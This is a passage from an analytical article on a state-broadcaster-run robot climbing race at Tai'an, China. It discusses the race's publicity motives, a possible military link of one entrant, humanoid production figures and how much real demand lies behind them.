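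Tai'an also published a list of more than 100 possible uses for embodied AI, including forest fire prevention, mountain maintenance and services for tourists. The list could help robot makers find customers, but it doesn't show that anyone has ordered robots for these uses.

Its offer of free testing may do more than the race did to support the claim that robots are leaving the laboratory. CCTV News reported that teams that train to the required standard at the foot of the mountain and register can test on the real stairway without paying for staff tickets or use of the site. At two climbs a day, a team could complete the 59 climbs from the earlier calculation in a month. The city's data bureau also plans to expand its collection of mountain data for developers. If teams contribute data on their failures as well as their successes, others could learn from them.

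### Who gains from a good story

The race was part of a series of CMG robot contests. CMG launched the first, for robot dogs, in February 2025. CMG's president, Shen Haixiong, is also a vice minister in the Communist Party's Publicity Department. CGTN's *CMG launches robot dog athletics competition* (2025) reports that Shen called the robotics industry a key indicator of a country's innovation and advanced manufacturing. In August 2025, CMG broadcast another contest for a week, which focused on practical uses, according to CGTN's *CMG Robot Skills Competition highlights China's tech advances* (2025).

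CMG, which also supplied much of the news about the race, therefore had a political reason to show progress as well as a commercial reason to attract viewers. But CCTV, the organiser's own network, interviewed Wang Xiao, a specialist who thought the robots still had much to prove.

The makers gained publicity even from failures. Xinhua reported that social media users mostly responded kindly to clips of robots falling and engineers gasping for breath, and in its view the attention was helping the public accept embodied AI. Publicity can also hurt a company, as Unitree found when another team's G1 overheated and became a trending topic under Unitree's name.

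One entrant may have had military connections. CCTV News reported that Wang Jian, the engineer whose colleagues took turns on the mountain, works for 中兵智能创新研究院 in Shenzhen. Companies in state arms maker Norinco's group often have names beginning with 中兵 (Zhongbing), but the race reports don't mention who owns the institute.

The possible link matters because a quadruped that can carry supplies up a mountain would also be useful to an army. Zhang Guoteng told CCTV News that quadrupeds already have military uses. The organisers' examples in Global Times were all civilian: emergency response, deliveries and mountain inspections.

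### Output and buyers

China had more than 400 humanoid models and made over 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to industry ministry figures reported by Global Times. That is an average of about 100 per model.

The robots are probably spread very unevenly across the 400 models. According to the research firm Omdia, cited by the Associated Press, AgiBot and Unitree each shipped more than 5,000 general-purpose embodied robots in 2025, and UBTech shipped more than 1,000. Omdia's category may not match the ministry's, but if a few companies make most of the humanoids, many of the models must exist in very small numbers.

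China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 encourages this growth by calling for faster development and use of products such as humanoids. The wider robot industry's revenue reached 165.5 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, up 24.5 per cent on a year earlier, according to 鲁网. But that revenue comes from much more than humanoids, so it isn't evidence that customers want 40,000 of them.

Production figures also don't show whether China is making too many humanoids. Some robots may be sitting in warehouses, and others may have gone to laboratories, shows or government-backed projects that won't order more. Rising inventories and heavy discounts would suggest overcapacity, while repeat orders from companies that had used the robots for a year would be good evidence of real demand.

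Zhang Guoteng's list of current uses suggests that humanoids mostly serve education, research and entertainment, and that factory work is still at the trial stage. In April, the Associated Press also wrote that widespread commercial use would take time.

Some robots have worked for longer periods. In November seven AlphaBot robots served drinks to journalists for seven straight days at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, according to People's Daily Online's *Tech innovator advances embodied intelligence with productivity-oriented robots* (2026). Their maker, Ai² Robotics, also has robots in service at the city's airport and in industry. A week of work is a better test of endurance than a 43-minute climb, although serving drinks puts much less strain on the motors. The article describes the robots as reliable but doesn't mention how often staff had to help them.
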